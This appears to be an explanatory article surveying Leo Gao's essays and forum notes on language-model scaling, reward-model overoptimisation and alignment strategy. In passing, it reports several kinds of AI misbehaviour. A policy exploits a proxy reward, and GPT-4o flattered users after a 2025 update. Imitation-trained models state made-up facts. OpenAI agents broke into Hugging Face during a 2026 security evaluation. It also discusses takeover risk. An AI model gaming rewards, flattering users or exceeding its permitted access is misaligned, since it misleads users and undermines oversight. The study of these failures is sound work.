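# Leo Gao's blog and public notes on scaling, interpretability and alignment research

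## The author, the blog and the ideas a reader needs first

Leo Gao is a machine-learning researcher who helped build some of the first openly available large language models and later worked at OpenAI on understanding and controlling such models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Since 2019 Gao has also written publicly about these models, first in essays on a personal blog and then mostly in posts and short notes on two web forums. In the early essays, Gao considers how capable a system could become if it only predicted text and its builders kept making it bigger. Much of the later writing concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

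In July 2020 Gao, Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that met on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but had kept the model private. EleutherAI set out to build a similar model that anyone could download. Leo Gao (2021), in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, called the group a "decentralized research collective" and a "glorified discord server".

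Gao led the work on the Pile, a collection of training text that EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. It holds about 825 gigabytes from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, program code and web pages. In March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, a family of language models trained on the Pile. The largest had 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's size. Gao also started the group's evaluation harness, a program that runs different language models on the same benchmarks so that their scores can be compared. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, later used it for its public leaderboard. This practical experience is a large part of why Gao wrote the essays. Gao wrote the 2021 essay because people who trained large models had picked up intuitions about them that alignment researchers elsewhere might not have.

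Gao then moved to OpenAI. In October 2022, Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published a paper measuring overoptimisation, which is when pushing a stand-in measure too far makes the thing it stands for worse. Later papers examined the inner workings of neural networks, one on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and one on circuits in November 2025, when Gao was still publishing from OpenAI.

### The blog and its copies

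The blog has had two addresses, bmk.sh and leogao.dev, and it is unclear whether one replaced the other. On 1 January 2020 a user of the Chinese site cnblogs reposted an essay from the blog and linked to the original at leogao.dev. The writer Gwern Branwen's website, gwern.net, keeps archive copies under the bmk.sh address, but one from August 2020 ends with a citation to leogao.dev.

Two of the essays date from 2019. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* is undated, but it discusses CTRL, a model that Salesforce released that September. *The Decade of Deep Learning*, published on 31 December, links to an earlier post on text generation, almost certainly *The Difficulties*. So the better-known survey was probably not the blog's first essay.

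The next two essays deal with what larger language models could become and how to align them. Gao published *Building AGI Using Language Models* on 17 August 2020. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has only a link post, *building agi using language models*, with the essay's opening paragraph and a short reader comment. The 2021 essay appears on LessWrong in full, dated 2 June 2021. Evan Hubinger, a moderator, added it to the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work on alignment.

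In May 2022 Gao turned to quick takes, the short informal notes that LessWrong collects on an author's "Shortform" page. Many are about research taste and alignment strategy. The quick takes are not settled positions, and neither are some of the essays. Gao warned at the start of the 2021 essay that it was mostly personal intuition and that experiments would probably prove it wrong within a year.

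### Loss and entropy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* Gao writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

p(x) ≈ p̂(x₁) · p̂(x₂ | x₁) · p̂(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here p is the true distribution of text, p̂ is the model's estimate of it, and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens. "Autoregressive" in the title refers to this scheme. To produce new text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

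Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures prediction error. For language models, the loss is the average surprise per token, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token given probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, one given probability ½ has a surprise of 1 bit, and one given probability 1/1000 has a surprise of about 10 bits.

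No model can get the average down to zero, because people do not write predictably. Suppose that in real text a certain phrase continues with "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. A model that correctly gives each word 50% still averages 1 bit. This unavoidable amount is the entropy of the text. A model that wrongly gives "heads" 90% and "tails" 10% scores 0.15 bits when "heads" comes up and 3.32 bits when "tails" does, for an average of 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits comes from the model's incorrect probabilities.

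The same split holds in general. If p is the true distribution and q the model's, the loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the entropy, which depends only on the text. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The identity follows from writing log q(x) as log p(x) − log(p(x)/q(x)) and splitting the sum. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same. So if a model's loss on fresh text equals the entropy, no test could tell its output from real text. Much of *Building AGI Using Language Models* depends on this fact.

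A language model imitates the mixture of writers in its training data, not any one careful person. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language, so we can't tell from a model's loss how much lower that loss could go.

### What Gao thought in 2019

At this point Gao did not expect size alone to be enough. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* is largely about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Gao acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote far better than anything before it, and thought that better language modelling might be a major step towards general AI. But Gao also saw flaws that "may not be fixable purely using the bigger-model paradigm".

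One flaw was repetition under beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Ari Holtzman and colleagues had found that GPT-2's most probable texts were dull and repetitive, though one would expect them to be the best. They concluded that looking for the likeliest text was the wrong goal, and proposed drawing at random from the more probable tokens at each step. Gao had run into the same problem with a home-made GPT-2 sampler and had patched it with an arbitrary penalty on repeated phrases, but blamed the model's training. Gao argued that the likeliest text under a perfect model is by definition the likeliest English text, and that such a model would give low probability to text so bland and repetitive because English is rarely like that.

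This doesn't quite work, because the most probable outcome need not resemble a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it a hundred times, the most likely sequence is a hundred heads, which in practice nobody will ever see. Similarly, the most probable text under a model with zero divergence from real English could still be dull. Holtzman and colleagues probably had the better diagnosis, although flaws in GPT-2's training may well have made the loops worse.

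Gao's other concern was exposure bias. During training a model sees only text written by people, but when it generates, it has to continue its own output. A small error makes the next prediction harder, which makes another error more likely. Gao cited reports that GPT-2's writing became incoherent after a certain length, but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal. The essay's proposed remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Since doing this from scratch was impractical for models as big as GPT-2, Gao suggested tuning an existing language model this way. The approach later became standard, though it wasn't new when Gao suggested it. OpenAI researchers had published such an experiment on GPT-2 in September 2019. Gao was too pessimistic about what larger models could do, as GPT-3 kept the same next-token training and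 could stay coherent for much longer.

*The Decade of Deep Learning* is an annotated reading list of fifteen main papers, which Gao chose for their influence rather than for being first or best. It starts with a 2011 paper on the ReLU, a simple component that made deeper networks easier to train. Next comes AlexNet, the image classifier that cut the error rate in the ImageNet contest from 26.2% to 15.3% in 2012. Later entries include the Go program AlphaGo and the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models since. The list ends with two papers on how very large networks train, one of which reports that making a network bigger can improve it even when it already has more than enough parameters to fit its data. Gao wrote that growing computing power had made networks "much larger and thus more powerful", and described GPT-2 as in many ways just a scaled-up version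 of its predecessor. GPT-2 has no entry because Gao had covered it in an earlier post. The conclusion is optimistic about AI but lists some weaknesses of neural networks, including that they "cannot generalize beyond individual tasks". That claim was already doubtful, since Gao had noted in the earlier post that GPT-2 set records on several datasets without training on them. Five months later, GPT-3 could translate, do simple arithmetic and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its input.

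### The scaling law

Three weeks after that survey, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts loss from model size, data or computing power. Theirs for computing power, or compute, was

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, and C_c is a constant that they fitted to their experiments. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute in the best way between a larger model and more training text. Multiply C by ten and the loss changes by a factor of 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. To halve it takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million.

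These are steep requirements, but the formula was surprisingly regular. It held across several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models and predict the loss of a far larger one. GPT-3 extended the range by about another factor of a hundred, and its loss was close to the prediction. By August 2020 Gao had come round, concluding from GPT-3 in *Building AGI Using Language Models* that simply making models bigger might reduce the loss all the way to the entropy.

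Taken literally, the formula cannot be right for ever. As C grows it heads for zero, and the entropy of text is more than zero. Kaplan and colleagues said as much, and Gao made the same point in 2021. The usual repair is to add a floor:

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

E is the entropy, and the second term, with newly fitted constants C₀ and α, is the divergence that more compute can still remove. OpenAI researchers fitted laws of this form to images and video in October 2020. For text, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E, the lowest achievable loss, at 1.69 nats in 2022, using a version of the law that treats model size and data separately. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A loss of 1.69 nats is about the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

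Hoffmann and colleagues' fit implies that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the distance between a model's loss and the floor. Their formula puts the loss of their own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, at about 1.94 nats. Ten times the compute would lower that to roughly 1.87, a drop of less than 4%, whereas the old formula, which has no floor, predicts a drop of 11%. The position of the floor is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI re-analysed the same experiments in 2024 and estimated it at about 1.82 nats. That is 0.13 nats above the first estimate, or half the distance between that estimate and Chinchilla's loss.

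A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model can do at that loss or whether it is aligned. Loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes and lies. If a model with the lowest achievable loss is given a page of bad medical advice, it will most likely continue with more, because that is what usually comes next.

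## 2020 to 2022: what larger language models could become, and how to align them

Gao published *Building AGI Using Language Models* in August 2020, less than three months after GPT-3 came out. Gao did not think GPT-3 was an AGI, since it had no memory of past interactions and pursued no goals. The essay sketches what someone could build around a better model of the same kind.

### From text predictor to agent

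Gao argued that a language model reduces its loss most by first learning spelling and grammar, which affect nearly every word. After that, it can only improve by learning harder things, such as how to stay on topic, be consistent, and predict what usually happens when someone drops a glass. Gao concluded that a model whose loss approaches the entropy of text must have a good world model, an internal representation of how things in the world behave. Gao also thought this assumption was the most likely to be wrong. Even if the loss kept falling, nobody knew how low it had to get, and the world model would only be about as good as that of the average person writing on the internet.

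A world model does not act, so Gao added a program that queries it in plain language to pursue a goal, such as getting as many paperclips as possible. Asking the model directly for the best action would probably fail, because it could not work out all the consequences in a single answer. Instead, the program describes the situation and asks for a list of possible actions. It also describes sequences of actions, such as spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, and asks how many paperclips each would bring. The program combines these answers using Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in AlphaGo. The search tries many sequences on the world model, averages the results that follow each possible first action, and picks the action with the best average.

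An action like "figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips" is too vague to carry out, so the language model splits it into smaller goals and then turns those into code, shell commands or key presses. The program's memory is also text. The model summarises each new web page or screenshot and occasionally deletes what no longer matters.

Much of this is recognisable in the agents of 2026. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent as a loop in which a language model produces either tool calls or replies to the user, while the surrounding software manages the text the model reads. The model picks the next tool call itself, without tree search, and the software returns the result. Gao expected an outside program to do the planning, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to do much of it themselves.

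In a footnote, Gao suggested a rough measure of how far GPT-3 was from being good enough. People who showed off GPT-3 usually generated several samples and kept the best one. Someone who keeps one sample in N is choosing from roughly the best 1/N of what the model writes. To write like that every time, a better model would have to give those texts N times as much probability, which lowers the total surprise of each by log₂ N bits. Over a sample of L tokens, that is log₂(N)/L bits per token. With N = 8 and L = 100, it is 0.03 bits per token.

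This is a small amount. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute would have cut Chinchilla's loss by about 0.1 bits per token. But Gao pointed out the following year that 0.03 bits is only a lower bound, because a model can also achieve the same reduction by memorising trivia, which doesn't make it more coherent.

### Resolution, and two ways for scaling to end

In June 2021, Gao wrote *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, which discusses the problem that a low loss is not enough to determine what a model has learned.

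A language model that predicts Wikipedia articles perfectly might have learned only which words go together. It might instead represent the things the articles describe, such as geese and cups of coffee, and the people who write about them. Or it might simulate every particle on Earth, including the editors. All three models would produce the same text, and if they only have to predict Wikipedia, modeling word statistics takes the fewest resources. But tweets have very different word statistics from an encyclopaedia, so if they are added to the training data, a model of word statistics has to start almost from scratch, while a model of people can reuse most of what it has learned.

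Gao said data had higher "resolution" when fewer states of the world could have produced it, and that higher resolution made it more useful to model the world instead of the words. Gao suggested raising resolution with text in many languages, images, video and artificial data such as machine-generated proofs. The difference mattered for alignment because a model of word statistics might pass every test and then fail when the world changed. It would also contain no concept of human values for an alignment method to use.

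At the time there was little evidence for this. Some came in 2022, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that the network represented the state of the board internally, and when they edited that representation, its predicted moves changed to match. So training on sequences alone can produce a world model, at least of something as simple as a board game.

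Gao then asked how the scaling law might end, given that the loss cannot fall below the entropy of text. In the weak scenario, the loss drifts off the curve and either stops short of the entropy or approaches it too slowly for anyone to afford to continue. Language models then never become very capable, so nobody needs to align them. In the strong scenario, the loss follows the curve down to the entropy, or gets close enough at a reasonable cost. Scaling would then be "literally all we need", and Gao thought we would probably be "screwed" without a plan.

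Which of these happens depends partly on the order in which a model learns. Suppose one token in a 100-token paragraph depends on a correct deduction, and the model is split evenly between two answers. Always getting that token right would save 1 bit in total, while a grammar rule that saves a tenth of a bit on every token would save 10 bits. The model will therefore learn the grammar first, and Gao worried that it would also learn the names of every town and the typical human typos before it got to reasoning. In the weak scenario it never finishes learning such details, but in the strong one it does, and its reasoning then improves suddenly, with hardly any warning in the loss.

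Neither scenario describes the following years well. Reasoning improved over several generations of models, and since 2024 much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Gao had allowed for something similar, writing that a training objective that gave more weight to logical coherence would bring very capable models sooner, though nobody had yet made one work. Gao also bet that no limitation of transformers would delay progress for long, and that has been right so far.

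### Four strategies

In the 2021 essay, Gao aimed for a weakly aligned system that would be safe enough to help researchers solve the harder problem of aligning an extremely powerful one. Gao did not expect any of the essay's strategies to align a system that powerful.

Gao was most interested in the strategy of extracting a reward model, which scores outputs in place of human judgement. A language model that has read enough about human values should represent them internally. Researchers might find that representation with interpretability tools, or fine-tune the model on an imperfect proxy for human values and hope that it picks up the real concept. Gao gave this about a 10% chance of working.

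Another option was to have the model imitate people, for example an Einstein with all of humanity's knowledge, running a thousand times faster. Gao noted that humans are not very well aligned themselves, but thought them better than many alternatives. A third option was to use imitation within a larger procedure. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Gao was "cautiously optimistic" about such procedures.

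The last was an oracle that only answers questions, perhaps only scientific ones, so that it never learns enough about people to deceive them. Gao thought this was the most likely to happen by default, because GPT-3 already came close. That was about right for the first few years, when the main products were chatbots, but developers then gave the same models tools and let them act. A crude form of the extraction idea also became standard practice. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a trained language model, replacing its text output with a single score, and fitting it to human choices between pairs of answers. They use these choices as a stand-in for human values and hope that fine-tuning on them is enough. Nobody has found a full representation of human values in a language model and read it out.

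### Why imitation leads to made-up facts

Later in 2021, in the forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao described a flaw that affects any plan based on imitation. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate recorded human demonstrations, and ordinary language modelling is a large-scale version of it. The flaw appears when the demonstrator and the model know different things.

Suppose a delivery company's staff chat with customers while looking at the parcel records on another screen. They can see the delivery date, so they write "it will arrive on Tuesday" without asking anything. A model trained on the chats without the records learns that staff name a day and don't ask questions. If the five weekdays are equally common, the model gives each a probability of 20%, picks one, states it as fact, and is wrong four times out of five.

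A footnote to *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* gives the general form:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the person does and h is the information that only the person has. Drawing x from the left-hand side is the same as guessing h from prior beliefs and then acting as if one had observed it. More training doesn't help, because the 20% figures are already the best possible predictions of what the staff will write. A model with the lowest achievable loss would still make up delivery dates, and would give no sign that its input was missing anything.

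If the model knows more than the demonstrator, the opposite error occurs. The model gathers information it doesn't need, ignores it, and makes a decision as poor as the person's, so people underestimate it. Imitation can go wrong even when both know the same facts. For example, if using a calculator carries a small penalty, a model that is worse than people at mental arithmetic but uses the calculator as often as they do will use it too rarely.

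Gao expected the problem to persist in superhuman models, and saw reinforcement learning as the natural remedy, because a consistently overconfident model earns less reward. Whether it does depends on how errors are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), found that most benchmarks score answers this way. OpenAI also compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 75% wrong and got 24% right. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 26% wrong and got 22% right. So developers can train a model to admit ignorance, but reinforcement learning does not do this automatically.

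The post drew only brief replies, which pointed to related work. One of the works was a 2021 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues on how a sequence model can treat its own guesses as evidence about the world and then build on them.

Gao worried that a model trained with reinforcement learning would exploit flaws in the reward. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the tuned model and the original. Gao doubted that this would be enough, because it penalizes fixing overconfidence as heavily as any other change. Gao hoped for a penalty that would apply only lightly to such fixes.

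### Steiner's question

Most of the comments on the 2021 essay were about a philosophical puzzle in which a scientist called Mary knows everything about colour but has never seen any. The question is whether she learns something when she first sees red. Gao replied that if she does, it would make no difference to anyone predicting the world from outside. Victor Levoso objected that Mary would notice the difference and might say so.

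Charlie Steiner asked whether a language model could be used inside an optimisation process, for instance to choose actions, "without just ending up in the equivalent of deepDream's pictures of Maximum Dog". DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, alters a picture to strengthen whatever an image network detects in it, and tends to fill the picture with dog faces. The picture that the network scores highest for "dog" looks nothing like a photograph of a dog. Gao's 2020 agent has the same weakness, because its tree search would favour plans for which the model overestimates the number of paperclips. Gao had already conceded that an extracted reward model might not withstand optimisation, and did not answer Steiner in the thread.

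Sixteen months later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Studying it requires knowing the true reward, and asking people for tens of thousands of judgements is expensive. The researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

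They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, in which the language model generates n answers and they keep the one the proxy scores highest, much like the cherry-picking in Gao's footnote. They measured how far the result had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 nats for n = 8. The footnote's estimate, log N, would give 2.1 nats. It is higher because it assumes that the chosen text always comes from the top eighth of the model's outputs, but the best of eight samples falls outside it about a third of the time.

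With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and gets back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

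Larger proxies could take more optimisation before the true reward fell. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. With 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would have, which fits Gao's earlier doubts. The researchers warned, however, that this result was sensitive to their settings. A reader commenting on Gao's forum post about the paper noticed that the penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but not the true reward, and Gao had no good explanation for this.

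Random noise in the proxy would not explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the true reward plus random noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise. But with equal variation in both, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and the true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike any that the proxy had trained on. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and then reward extremely long ones. This is the same problem as Steiner's Maximum Dog. A learned reward model is therefore safe to optimise against for a while, and how long depends on its size and its data.

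### What later work found

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), they found the same rise and fall, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall itself seems better established than either formula.

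One proposed remedy is to combine several reward models. When a reader of the forum post asked whether ten models with 10 million parameters each would do better than one with 100 million, Gao guessed that the ten would do "a lot worse" if trained in the obvious way. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles helped in Gao's setup, but they compared them with single models the same size as each member, which is an easier test. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not end it, because the members often made the same mistake. In one case, all the members favorably scored a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

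The 2022 paper gave no clear law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak reward for the smallest proxy. Plain log M did almost as well there, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

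All of these experiments except Rafailov's use a reward model as the truth, and Rafailov's uses GPT-4 as the judge. None of them captures the gap between what people approve of and what they want, which Gao thought might be most of the difficulty. An example of this gap came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to agree with nearly anything, including a user's claim to be a god. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it overpowered the other rewards. The standard tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it three days later.

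## 2022 to 2026: notes on research taste and alignment strategy

From May 2022 on, most of Gao's public writing was quick takes on LessWrong. Gao wrote in one that short notes are easier to write when you irrationally believe nobody will read them. Expecting a large audience brought on perfectionism and a wish to present "a fictitious version of myself". Many of the notes are about food, cities or sleep. Those on machine-learning research and AI safety add up to a fairly consistent position, though Gao never set it out as a single argument.

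### Choosing what to work on

In his list of lessons from machine-learning research, Gao describes impact as extremely long-tailed, meaning a few results account for most of the value. If 99 out of a hundred projects are worth 1 unit each and one is worth 1,000, doing all the ordinary projects twice as well adds 99 units, or 9% of the total. Doubling the chance of finding the big one adds about ten times as much. Gao therefore considers direction more important than execution, and thinks most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. He thinks people early in their careers should work on whatever motivates them and teaches them the most, so they can aim for the big results later.

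Nobody can see directly which projects are in the tail. Gao also notes in the list that a good idea can take many tries before it works, and added in late 2024 that even simple ideas often need a tremendous amount of effort. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a direction, and a researcher who executes badly will abandon good ideas along with bad ones. Execution matters more than the list suggests, because it is how people find out whether a direction was right.

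In another note, Gao treats the risk of failure as a budget. Someone doing incremental work might accept a 10% chance of failure and someone attempting a breakthrough might accept 90%, but in both cases risk comes from many places besides the main idea. The chances of success multiply, so if an idea has a 20% chance of being right and the project also needs three new components that each have an 80% chance of working, the project has about a 10% chance of success. Replacing the three components with proven ones would roughly double that chance.

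Gao also thinks that researchers who settle into a comfortable niche keep producing papers but make fewer breakthroughs. A related note is about people who ignore the usual tests of research, such as conference papers, successful products and accurate predictions, and look to a small community for approval. Gao agrees that academia has terrible incentives, but points out that outsiders know roughly how hard the usual tests are and can't tell what the small community's approval is worth. One reader replied that you can just look at the work. Another, who had sat on hiring committees, said there isn't time to read every applicant's papers properly, especially outside one's own field.

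### Bugs, baselines and broken tools

According to Gao's list, any shocking result in your own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug until you have shown otherwise. The 80% is a rule of thumb, but a simple example shows how it could be that high. Suppose one experiment in ten has a serious bug, and 40% of those experiments produce a shocking result, compared with 1% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 experiments, 40 would be shocking because of a bug and 9 because of a real discovery, so bugs would cause about 82% of the shocking results. Gao also warns that in a long enough project some bug will almost certainly invalidate weeks or months of work. Careful testing helps but slows everything down, and Gao doesn't know where the right balance is.

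A reader who had spent half a year learning machine learning intensively confirmed nearly the whole list. In several experiments, they had set up attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, incorrectly and concluded that it didn't do much. Another time, a mistake erased a network's memory at each step. Someone in quantitative trading reported the same experience with research in that field. A third reader suggested that random-matrix theory may explain surprising results that aren't bugs. This is the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, where striking patterns can appear by chance.

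Gao treats other people's results similarly. He writes that most papers don't replicate, and that most techniques look good only when researchers compare them with a weak baseline (a simpler method used for comparison). For example, Coste and colleagues used a somewhat weak baseline in their work on reward model ensembles.

Gao's remedy is to run experiments mainly to convince yourself. As a beginner, Gao didn't want to run any experiment that wouldn't appear in the paper. Gao later thought it reasonable to run 20 experiments for each one that appeared, because the hard part is finding something true and not obvious, and making the final figures is easy.

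Much of the remaining time goes to tools. Gao pointed out that a program that works 90% of the time feels fine when you run it by hand but is nearly useless in an automated chain. Ten such steps in a row all succeed only 35% of the time, compared with 90% if each step is 99% reliable. For the same reason, Gao got little out of AI tools at that point. If a chatbot is badly wrong on one question in ten, you have to check every answer. A reader replied that 90% reliability is quite useful when software can detect the failures, because a person then only has to handle the remaining 10%.

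Gao's infrastructure used to break every few days, and repairs could leave Gao with almost no progress for weeks. It still breaks, but coding agents now fix it, which Gao called a "game changer". The agents also introduce new ways to ruin an experiment, but they make sanity checks take much less effort, and Gao was starting to think that this might matter more.

### Fast feedback, deep context and what nobody can test

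Gao considers rapid feedback incredibly important for progress. In one note, Gao mentions a well-known story about a photography class in which students told to take many decent pictures ended up with better ones than students told to take a single excellent picture. Gao asks whether the effect replicates, especially outside photography.

Gao also thinks that doing a job well depends largely on absorbing a huge amount of context by reading, talking to people, checking the reasoning behind claims that others accept, and memorising the rough size of important numbers. A headline or summary is enough about half the time, but otherwise it hides an important caveat. Someone with ten times the context can look almost like a magician. One reader had tried letting a language model absorb the context instead, which felt faster, but after a day or so the reader could no longer follow what the model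 had built.

This kind of understanding takes time, so Gao objects to valuing an hour of research at one's salary divided by hours worked. Much of the value comes from flashes of insight, and more hours don't reliably produce more of them. A reader countered that in a start-up, extra hours from the same person can be worth more than the earlier ones. Gao agreed that extra hours can be worth either more or less, and that an hour is worth more when you have critical context.

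The advice to seek fast feedback causes a problem in alignment. Gao has warned that the field works well only where feedback is easy to get, and an early note shows why this is hard to avoid. It gives two responses to the premise that progress without experiments is very difficult. One is that researchers should find experiments wherever they can. The other is that they must learn to progress without them, because no safe experiment exists close to a catastrophe. Both are right. Experiments on today's models can show that a method fails, but they can't show that it would hold in a system able to take over, where the first failure might leave no chance to try again. Researchers who only choose problems with quick results will choose their direction by convenience, even though Gao argues that direction matters most.

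Gao sees the same pull behind the popularity of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Gao thinks people work on it because they can make progress, not because it is commercially useful. In another note, Gao suggests that showy results spread because they are easy to explain. Anyone can understand that researchers changed a model's internal activity and made it talk about geese, while the best conceptual work can take hours to absorb. Gao works on interpretability too, but argues for it on the grounds that people should fully understand these networks.

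Gao's "no magic ood" principle is a partial answer to the feedback problem. "Ood" stands for "out of distribution", meaning situations unlike those in training. Many alignment proposals simply assume, at some step, that the model will behave well in such situations. Gao wants proposals to avoid that assumption, rely on it less than their rivals do, or test it and understand it deeply. Gao blames this habit of assuming good behavior on the years when machine-learning papers kept showing that absurdly simple methods worked if the network was big enough.

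Gao applied this to a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, after only skimming the paper. As Gao understood it, developers would train a model only on true statements, rewriting any doubtful claim as "Bob said X", and then ask it whether a plan would destroy the world. Gao objected that nothing guarantees truthful answers to questions so unlike the training data. One reader noted that forecasts of AI capabilities often contain the same kind of leap. Another expected capabilities to generalise further than alignment, because real training environments are full of mislabelled data and loopholes that their designers never noticed.

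Gao thinks alignment researchers must learn to find the counterexample to any scheme, and then learn which assumptions they can safely make anyway. This resembles the mathematician Terence Tao's description of how students move from loose intuition to rigour, and only then to intuition they can trust. Researchers who stop at finding counterexamples make no progress, because any plan has flaws if examined closely enough.

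Real incidents are another source of feedback. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Gao asked how much effort to spend studying the incident. The break-in was a real failure, but worse ones might come soon, along with better AI assistance for analysing them.

### The race and the ability to pause

In an early note, Gao describes AI development as a race between capabilities and alignment. Humanity loses if a system becomes powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe before researchers can align such a system. If researchers get there first, humanity is safe only for the moment, because alignment research must keep up with every more capable system that follows. Gao thought there was a "worryingly large chance" of losing even this first part of the race.

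This is why Gao thinks the ability to pause would matter even if one generation of AI were aligned. The aligned systems could help align their successors, as Gao had hoped in the 2021 essay, but that takes time. Competition could force developers to build the next generation before they or their AI systems know how to make it safe.

Gao disputes the common objection that AI is too profitable to pause, using housing in the San Francisco Bay Area as a counterexample. Any one of the region's dozens of municipalities could collect enormous tax revenue by allowing dense building, but none does, and the region gives up trillions of dollars as a result. Local opposition can therefore block something very profitable. But those residents are protecting their own neighbourhoods, while an AI pause would require governments that distrust one another to pause together.

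They would also need a way to check on each other. Gao is interested in verifying how much of a data centre's computing capacity its declared work uses. Serving a given model takes nearly the same number of matrix multiplications, the basic operation in neural networks, however clever the programming. Inspectors could therefore estimate how much capacity is left over for secret work. It is much harder to know how much memory the work should need.

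If a pause did provide a decade or two, Gao thought the most important use of that time might be building an institution that gives well-calibrated answers to a wide range of factual questions and can resist political capture. Gao was less sure about weak regulation, and compared it with the US Civil Rights Act of 1957, asking whether that act had helped or harmed the cause of civil rights in the long run.

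### A vegan campaigner and a defence contract

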